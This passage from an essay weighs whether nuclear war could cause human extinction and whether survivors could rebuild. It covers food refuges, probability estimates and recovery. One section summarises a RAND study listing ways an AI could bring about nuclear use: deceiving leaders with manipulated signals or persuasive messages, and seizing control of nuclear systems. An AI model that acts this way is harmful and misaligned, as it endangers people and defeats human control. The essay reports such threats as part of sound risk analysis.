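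The claim that extinction cannot be excluded is also weak, because it fits a probability of one in ten or one in a million. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* argues that there is essentially no way to know without fighting the war, and that the debate distracts from a danger that is already terrible enough. The second point is fair when the aim is to prevent war, but evidence about who would have food can still narrow the range of plausible probabilities considerably.

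### Food in the Southern Hemisphere

Boyd and Wilson, in *Islands, nuclear winter and trade disruption*, looked for island nations that could feed themselves through a nuclear winter. They reduced each country's 2013 food energy production by the crop losses that Xia's group had calculated, then identified the islands that would still produce at least 2,200 kilocalories (kcal) per person per day. Five of 38 met this threshold for a war with 150 Tg of soot, four of them in the Southern Hemisphere.

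| Island nation | Food produced in 2013, kcal per person per day | After 150 Tg of soot | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

Peer review later changed some of the figures but not the list of islands.

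The calculation assumes that farms still have fuel and that people share the food fairly. New Zealand imports its refined fuel and many of its machine parts, and Boyd and Wilson think the loss of trade could push it back to something like eighteenth-century farming. Its surplus is also mostly milk. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* finds that, at current production levels, New Zealand's frost-resistant crops could not feed all its citizens after a nuclear war. Much would therefore depend on whether grass kept growing for the cows. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions might cope with global catastrophes, likewise rates large islands highly but warns that those without the industry to make fuel and medicines could quickly run short.

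Shortages of supplies such as fertiliser and pesticides could cut harvests by up to 70 per cent, according to one estimate in the previous section. If that happened on top of the climate losses, Australia would still produce about 2,800 kcal per person a day, enough for everyone. New Zealand would produce 1,200, enough for a little over half of its people. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have smaller margins, but many families there already grow their own food with little fuel or fertiliser.

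Australia is a more likely target than the others because it hosts American intelligence and submarine communications bases. A few warheads could kill many Australians and wreck ports and refineries, but they could not destroy farming across a country almost as large as the mainland United States.

These problems could greatly affect how many people die and whether industry survives, but they fall far short of causing extinction. If 99 per cent of the people in Australia and New Zealand died, more than 300,000 would be left, many times any common estimate of the minimum viable population. The weakness of the argument is that the same climate and crop models were used to assess all five islands. If those models badly underestimate cooling in the Southern Hemisphere, several of the refuges could fail.

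### Oman's estimate and the chance that it is wrong

Shulman asked Luke Oman, a climate scientist who had worked with Alan Robock on the 2007 study of a war producing 150 Tg of soot, whether such a war could kill everyone. Oman estimated the probability at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. He expected survivors to live mainly on fish and whatever they could grow without fuel or fertiliser, and he thought places like New Zealand would suffer relatively little. Two colleagues he consulted described the probability as "very close to 0" and "very low".

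Oman mainly compared the war to the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Indonesia about 70,000 years ago. He thought the eruption might have changed the climate about as much as the war would, and humans had survived it with no modern technology and a much smaller population. Oman agreed with the reason Shulman suggested for the low figure, which was that many such eruptions must have happened over tens of millions of years without wiping out our ancestors.

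Later evidence weakens this comparison. Chad Yost and his colleagues reported in 2018 that sediments from Lake Malawi show no sign of severe cooling in East Africa after Toba. If the eruption did little to the climate where people lived, their survival is weak evidence that anyone would survive a nuclear winter. Oman anticipated part of this problem, saying that if Toba caused less cooling than he had assumed but still nearly wiped out humanity, the probability of extinction would be significantly higher. But more recent evidence also casts doubt on the near-extinction. Together, these findings remove some support for his estimate but don't show that it is too low.

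Shulman also objected that a probability of 1 in 10,000 is small enough for errors in the model to matter. Oman agreed, and put the chance that the Southern Hemisphere would fare materially worse than he had assumed at about 1 to 5 per cent. If that chance is 3 per cent and, purely for illustration, extinction would then have a 1 per cent chance, this possibility alone would add 3 in 10,000 to the risk, three times the top of Oman's range. A very low estimate therefore needs strong evidence against the scenarios it leaves out.

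Oman's figure could also overstate the danger, because it assumes that 150 Tg of soot has reached the atmosphere, and many wars between the United States and Russia might not produce that much.

### Larger arsenals and a second disaster

Arsenals could grow beyond their current size. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and could build that many again. Shulman asked Oman about an arsenal a hundred times larger, and both thought the damage would grow more slowly than the number of weapons because the number of cities to burn is limited. Oman thought the location of the fires would matter more than the number of weapons. A war that burned cities across the Southern Hemisphere would be much more dangerous to humanity than one that dropped extra warheads on Moscow and Washington.

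Weapon designers could also make fallout last longer, for example by wrapping a warhead in cobalt. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, noted that such changes would reduce a weapon's explosive power and would be a big change in strategy. The commenter gave that change about a 3 per cent chance of happening within 70 years, and said nobody had built such a weapon, with the possible exception of a Russian underwater weapon.

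A second disaster could strike while survivors were still struggling with the first. The frost-resistant crop study estimates that eruptions at least as large as Tambora's in 1815 happen about 1.6 times in a thousand years, which gives about a 1.6 per cent chance of one during a ten-year nuclear winter. Tambora's eruption cooled the world's land by about 1.9 °C the following year. Another of that size would worsen the famine, but it would be unlikely to kill everyone who had survived a much larger shock. An engineered disease would be more dangerous if it spread before the war cut travel between continents.

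A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, another forum essay, argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, because a war could contribute to other disasters or help permanently awful regimes take over. This seems a better reason for concern than the idea that cold or fallout would kill everyone. The indirect risk is also much harder to quantify, because it depends on events long after the war.

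### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do it. The researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and the deliberate heating of the planet.

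The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways in which the researchers thought AI could lead to nuclear use:

- A government could deliberately build AI into its nuclear decisions.
- AI could deceive leaders, either with persuasive messages about an enemy or with manipulated technical data and signals.
- AI could take unauthorised control of nuclear systems through computer networks if safeguards had become weak.

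The manipulated signals are a deliberate version of the false warnings that software can produce by accident. RAND accepted that these routes might lead to nuclear use, but found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained why in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world, people are too numerous and too spread out for it to target them all. Striking the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

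It would be hard for a nuclear war to kill everyone, because governments would aim at military forces, industry or cities and would have no reason to attack remote villages in places like Vanuatu. A war that began with a false warning would be even less suited to causing extinction, since leaders on both sides would be trying to save their own countries. RAND concluded that none of its three scenarios would plausibly end in extinction unless somebody intended it.

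Of the other two threats, the researchers could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases, and they considered the mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases a true extinction threat. They added that an attacker could combine methods, such as by releasing a disease and then firing nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. Survivors of any such disaster would be more vulnerable to the next one. RAND's nuclear conclusion therefore applies only to today's weapons used on their own, and the researchers did not attach a probability to it.

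### What the published probabilities mean

The chance that nuclear war will cause human extinction is the product of two other chances:

chance of a large enough war × chance that such a war kills everyone

Oman estimated only the second, whereas most other published figures combine the two. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent over the next hundred years, but this includes an unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he judged that the risk of nuclear war had since risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a potential new arms race.

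The Forecasting Research Institute compared the results of its 2022 tournament with Ord's figure and several others, including those from a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. The 2015 report covered risks of "infinite impact", meaning extinction or a collapse without recovery.

| Source and date | Outcome | Assumes a war? | Probability |
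|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction through nuclear wars before 2100 | No | 1% |
| Oman, 2012 | No survivors after a war with 150 Tg of soot | Yes | 0.001% to 0.01% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | "Infinite impact" from nuclear war by 2115 | No | 0.005% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe through nuclear war by 2120 | No | 0.1% |
| Tournament, 13 nuclear experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | No | 0.55% |
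| Tournament, 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | No | 0.074% |

*Tournament figures are medians.*

The tournament also asked about a nuclear catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The experts' median was 8 per cent and the superforecasters' was 4 per cent. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that the experts put the chance of extinction, once such a catastrophe had happened, at about 7 per cent, and the superforecasters at a little under 2 per cent. (This is only a rough guide, because the ratio of two medians need not match what any individual believed.)

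The two groups' estimates therefore differed by a factor of two for catastrophe but more than seven for extinction. The institute thinks the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Even the superforecasters' implied 2 per cent is about 200 times the top of Oman's range, even though Oman considered an extremely large war and the tournament's catastrophe could be much smaller. Part of the gap may come from the tournament's definition of extinction. If the only people left were 4,000 on an island, the forecasters would count humanity as extinct, while Oman would count it as surviving.

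All of these figures are judgments, because two nuclear-armed powers have never used their weapons on each other and there is no record from which to calculate how often such a war would cause extinction. Even for the chance of a catastrophe, one tournament team found that different ways of using the historical record changed the estimate by a factor of ten or more. The experts' median comes from only 13 people, and Oman said that he had never made such an estimate before and might be far off. Forecasters usually improve by finding out whether they were right, but no one would survive to check a correct forecast of extinction.

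*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* calculates an annual extinction risk of about 6 in a trillion. The calculation is far more likely than that to contain a serious mistake, so the figure is much too precise to take literally.

The physical evidence supports the low estimates better than the experts' implied 7 per cent. Australia's food production would have to fall by more than three-quarters beyond the modelled losses before the country could no longer feed all its people, and even then many would survive. For a war with today's arsenals, it seems reasonable to put the chance of extinction well below 1 per cent. The evidence is too limited to choose between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000.

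## Whether survivors could rebuild

A few million survivors in the Southern Hemisphere would keep humanity from going extinct, but their descendants might never again make antibiotics, tractors or steel. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord would both call such a permanent loss an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future, and he lists permanent stagnation as one form. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions require the loss to be permanent.

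"Collapse" has several meanings. According to Roman in *Theories and Models*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. By that standard many societies have collapsed, including the western Roman Empire. The philosopher William MacAskill uses a stricter definition in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to a summary of his chapter by the video channel A Happier World, a civilisation has collapsed when it can no longer make most industrial technology. Nothing like that has ever happened to the whole world, so every argument about recovery has to extrapolate from smaller disasters.

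### Parfit's comparison

In his argument about extinction, Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could stay habitable for at least another billion years, so nearly all of human history might still be to come.

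Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million more years, with eight billion people alive at any time, each living 80 years. That makes 100 trillion future lives. The first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, while the second would kill 80 million more and prevent those 100 trillion future lives.

The first war is so much better only if the survivors rebuild. If their descendants never industrialised and the population stayed at 500 million, about 94 per cent of those future lives would never happen. Even a 1 per cent chance of this would mean losing nearly a trillion lives on average, more than 100 times the number killed in the war. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, point out that the chance of recovery therefore matters greatly in practice to anyone who accepts Parfit's argument.

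Many people distrust the argument because it can make billions of deaths look secondary. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, an essay on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, objects to longtermism on similar grounds, saying that longtermists would have us worry much less about people alive today than about the distant future. One can also argue that people who never exist lose nothing, unlike people who die in a war. The million years in the example is also a guess, and could just as easily have been a thousand.

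Preventing nuclear war makes sense on either view, and Parfit did not say that killing 99 per cent of humanity would be a minor matter. The two views differ more over preparations, such as whether to spend money on food that could save a billion people or on a refuge that could save a few thousand. Recovery matters even without Parfit's argument, because the survivors' descendants might have to live without medicine.

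### Why survivors might manage

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, made one of the most detailed cases for optimism in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). She considered disasters that killed 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of humanity. Even in the last case, which would leave about 800,000 people, she thought extinction within a generation "fairly unlikely". She called the work a first step, and her best guess was that extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

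Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate places. If there were 800 groups of 10,000 people and each had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out would be 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A local drought or epidemic fits that assumption well, but a nuclear winter would affect every group at once, so the true chance would be higher.

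Rodriguez also expects a "grace period" in which survivors could live on leftover supplies while they learned to farm. She takes the term from Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation. If 99 per cent of people died suddenly, the remaining food might last for years. But in a nuclear famine most victims would eat for weeks or months before they died, so shops and granaries could be nearly empty by then. The grace period is more convincing for tools, clothes and spare parts, which starving people would leave behind.

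Survivors would also start with domesticated crops, which took early farmers thousands of years to develop from wild plants. Some modern varieties, such as hybrid maize, would be of little use because they do not breed true from saved seed. Older varieties do, and seed banks around the world store them. Rodriguez thinks that with good crop rotation, simple fertilisers and basic machinery, one farm worker could feed five other people, freeing them for other work.

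Many of the survivors' machines would break, but survivors could build copies. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and others have since done the same. Other machine tools depend on the precision screw, which early engineers needed two or three centuries to perfect, but survivors could take one from an abandoned lathe.

Written knowledge would be hard to destroy completely. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. She expects around 80,000 to survive in countries that have very dry regions, where paper lasts longest. That estimate is too high, since most libraries in such a country may be in its wetter parts. But a few hundred good libraries would be enough to preserve germ theory, crop rotation and basic chemistry.

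After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian to plan for microfilming the books a later civilisation would need. The librarian worked out that this meant 500,000 volumes. They dropped the idea, partly because it might cause panic and partly because they thought libraries in university towns would survive.

### Recoveries with and without help

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover, but the plague did little lasting damage to its technology or economy. Some historians think the plague helped the economy, because survivors had more land per person and could demand higher wages. Others think those gains disappeared within a century. The plague left fields, tools and animals intact, and most Europeans lived in villages that grew their own food.

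The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed nine-tenths of the buildings. A limited train service and the water pumps were working again within days, and a bank reopened although the bomb had killed its staff. The city's population recovered within about a decade. But the rest of Japan could send relief workers, food and spare parts. In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill says he deliberately chose "examples of strikingly speedy recovery".

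Other recoveries have been slower. The city of Rome had about a million inhabitants at its ancient peak and did not have that many again until the 1930s, though this exaggerates the delay because Europe had overtaken Roman technology long before then. After the palaces of Bronze Age Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries. They regained it by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who still had writing.

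Outside help therefore mattered in both fast and slow recoveries, and after a worldwide collapse there would be none. But a nuclear war would probably not cause collapse everywhere. If Australia or Argentina kept functioning governments and some industry, they could help other regions as the rest of Japan helped Hiroshima, though far fewer helpers would have to support far more people.

### An estimate of 97 per cent or more

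In a separate draft, Rodriguez estimated how long recovery would take if survivors lost even farming and had to start again as hunter-gatherers. She chose this scenario to be pessimistic, and it is much worse than the food studies suggest for the Southern Hemisphere. She put the chance of regaining technological civilisation at 97 to 99.99 per cent.

Farming arose independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expected it to return quickly. The industrial revolution happened only once, which makes it hard to say whether it was likely or a fluke. She assumed that the right conditions for it arise at random, after an average wait of 10,000 years in her best guess and 90,000 in her pessimistic one. She then estimated how much faster survivors would industrialize the second time.

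| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and old machines | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied | About 3 to 90 times |

Dividing the average waits by these speeds gives a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic guess of 1,000 to 33,000. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, a factor Rodriguez calls "very speculative". Without that factor, the second industrial revolution could arrive anywhere from half as fast to nine times as fast as the first, and the best guess would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

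The final step asks whether something like an asteroid or a supervolcano would kill everyone during the wait:

chance of lasting long enough = (1 − yearly risk of natural extinction)^(years needed)

The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests a yearly risk below 1 in 870,000, which produces the 97 per cent for the longest wait. The history of *Homo sapiens* alone is shorter and only shows that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. With that figure, Rodriguez's odds for the pessimistic case fall to between 32 and 93 per cent. (Applying it to the full 33,000 years would actually give about 9 per cent.)

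Rodriguez's 97 per cent figure assumes that people will industrialise if natural conditions allow them enough time. It leaves out wars, engineered diseases and permanent shortages, so the remaining 3 per cent is not an estimate of the total chance that recovery fails.

Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after writing it and warned that parts of it were likely to be "substantially wrong". By then she thought stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because of extreme climate change, but she gave no new figure. Some readers thought she had been too pessimistic about how long rebuilding would take. One commenter estimated that hunter-gatherers with books and ruins to learn from could rebuild industry in about 200 years.

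MacAskill's book and Haydn Belfield's chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", in the academic collection *How Worlds Collapse*, are also fairly optimistic, but the three opinions are not independent. Some of Rodriguez's research went into MacAskill's book, according to a comment on the forum post *modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*. MacAskill gave her guidance on the project, and she drew heavily on conversations with Belfield and Dartnell.

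### Coal, charcoal and scrap

Britain industrialised by burning coal from seams that miners could reach with simple tools. People have since used up much of the easiest coal and oil. Edwin Drake's well in Pennsylvania struck oil about 21 metres down in 1859, but oil companies now drill through kilometres of rock, often under the sea. MacAskill (2022) recommended an essay by Dartnell that he said "unfortunately concludes" that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult.

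There is still a lot of coal. BP's statistical review put the world's proved reserves at about 1,070 billion tonnes at the end of 2020, more than a century's worth at the current rate of mining. Rodriguez points out that in 2018 one surface mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850.

Both figures overstate how easily survivors could get the coal. Proved reserves are those that companies can extract profitably with modern equipment. The Wyoming mine uses enormous machines to strip away the rock above the coal, and people with shovels would get only a tiny fraction as much. Wyoming also has nuclear missile silos, which are likely targets, so it would probably have few survivors.

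But a small population would need much less. In 1850, Britain mined about 2.4 tonnes of coal for each of its 21 million people. Australia has about 150 billion tonnes of proved reserves, some of it already exposed in open pits. If survivors could reach just 1 per cent of this, it would supply a million people at the British rate for about 600 years. So a coal shortage is unlikely to prevent recovery from a war in the next few decades, at least in Australia. The risk grows as mining companies keep taking the most accessible coal first.

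Charcoal can replace coal in many uses, and Brazil still makes some of its iron with it. Survivors could start an industrial economy with charcoal, but they would struggle to support a large one because growing the wood takes so much land. If a hectare of woodland grows five tonnes of wood a year, and a tonne of charcoal takes five tonnes of wood, then replacing Britain's coal in 1850 would have taken 50 million hectares, more than twice the area of Great Britain. At the same rate per person, a million people would need 2.4 million hectares, about a quarter of New Zealand's forest.

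New Zealand gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower. The dams could last for many decades after the war if people maintained them, though the turbines and transformers would eventually need parts that New Zealand does not make. Simple windmills would help less. Rodriguez cites one that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. By her figures, the average American's total energy use is about 90,000 kilowatt hours a year.

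Survivors would have plenty of metal. Rich countries have roughly ten tonnes of steel per person in their buildings, vehicles and machines, so a country that lost 99 per cent of its people would have about 1,000 tonnes for each survivor. Much of it would rust, but melting the remaining scrap would take far less energy than making iron from ore.

### Lost skills and missing parts

Surgeons and toolmakers learn a lot that books cannot teach by working beside someone who already knows how. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, compares this kind of learning to photocopying, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher. In a large population, a few pupils surpass the teacher and pass on something better, but a small population may have no such pupils, and the skill then gets worse with each generation. People on the Torres Islands of Vanuatu once lost the ability to build seaworthy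 canoes.

Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that she would expect critical skills to be lost for certain only if about 99.99 per cent of people died. If 10,000 people worldwide knew how to do something and 99 per cent of them died, 100 would be left. But many of these people work in the industrial cities that a nuclear war would destroy, and a hundred experts on different continents could not easily work together.

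Modern industry also depends on parts and materials from around the world. Natural rubber grows only in the tropics, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Dartnell and several Princeton researchers think civilisation could break down even if no more than half of humanity died, because efficient supply chains cope badly with large shocks. Rodriguez thinks the four billion survivors of such a disaster would keep essential systems running somewhere.

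Her view seems reasonable for a disaster that leaves factories standing, but a major nuclear war would not leave them standing. Even so, people could lose advanced chips and still have an industrial civilisation. Factories in 1950 made steel, fertiliser and penicillin without them. Survivors would probably return to older technology that they could make locally, and the main danger is that they would have to resort to even older technology after the last spare parts wore out.

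A growing population would help to reverse this. At 2.2 per cent a year, the highest rate of global population growth ever recorded, a population grows tenfold in a little over a century. Early farming societies grew far more slowly, mostly because so many children died, but settlers in colonial America had plenty of land and their numbers doubled about every 25 years.

### A changed climate and a second disaster

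Nuclear winter would end within about a decade, but global warming would remain. MacAskill thinks it is hard to see how even severe warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. In a passage that Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes, he says that farmers could adapt, that temperate regions would suffer less than the tropics and that frozen land would become usable. His argument is weaker for a society that has already collapsed, because farmers who cannot buy new seeds, irrigation pumps or food from abroad have far fewer ways to adapt. Rodriguez worries that very high temperatures could make farming harder than it was for the first farmers, and that those temperatures would last for hundreds of thousands of years. A collapse would, however, stop most emissions.

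Survivors might also fight another war. Some nuclear weapons would probably remain, and a weakened government might use them to seize food or land. The nuclear danger would fade over time because many modern warheads need tritium, a radioactive gas. Half of it decays every 12 years, and only advanced industry can replace it.

Natural disasters would keep happening. Eruptions as large as Tambora's occur about 1.6 times in a thousand years, as given earlier, so a 300-year recovery would have nearly a 40 per cent chance of including one. Farming societies lived through Tambora in 1815, so another eruption that size would be more likely to delay recovery than to end it. A new epidemic could do more harm if it killed the few people who still had a vital skill.

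A civilisation that recovered could also collapse again, since it would be able to rebuild nuclear weapons. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild civilisation once or perhaps a few times, but is much less sure there are enough to do so many times. Another forum essay, *fruit picking as an existential risk*, argues that each attempt would be harder because earlier civilisations had already used the best resources. If the chance of recovering from each collapse were 90 per cent, the chance of recovering from three in a row would be 73 per cent.

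### Recovering late, or recovering badly

A recovery that took centuries would not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's or Ord's sense, but it would be terrible for the people who lived through it. In the early nineteenth century, about 43 per cent of children worldwide died before they were five. Survivors who remembered to boil water, wash their hands and treat diarrhoea with sugar and salt could keep the rate well below that, though it would still be much higher than today's.

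Belfield thinks a collapse is unlikely to be permanent or to lead to extinction, though neither outcome can be ruled out. In a comment on the video summary of MacAskill's chapter, Belfield wrote that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. They might be much worse than today's. For example, a government that kept order during a famine by rationing food at gunpoint might not give up its powers when harvests recovered, and its neighbours might copy it because it had survived.

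One commenter on Rodriguez's draft had a similar worry that mass death might favour less trusting people, and that a society with worse values might later build those values into powerful AI, which could make them permanent. Allowing for this and for the physical obstacles, the commenter guessed, without using a model, that such a catastrophe would reduce humanity's long-term potential by about 10 per cent.

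Rodriguez expects good institutions to speed up recovery because institutions can last for centuries, often longer than buildings or machines. If she is right, bad institutions could also last for centuries. But no government has lasted forever, and a government without modern weapons, surveillance or communications would find it especially hard to stop people from leaving or rebelling.
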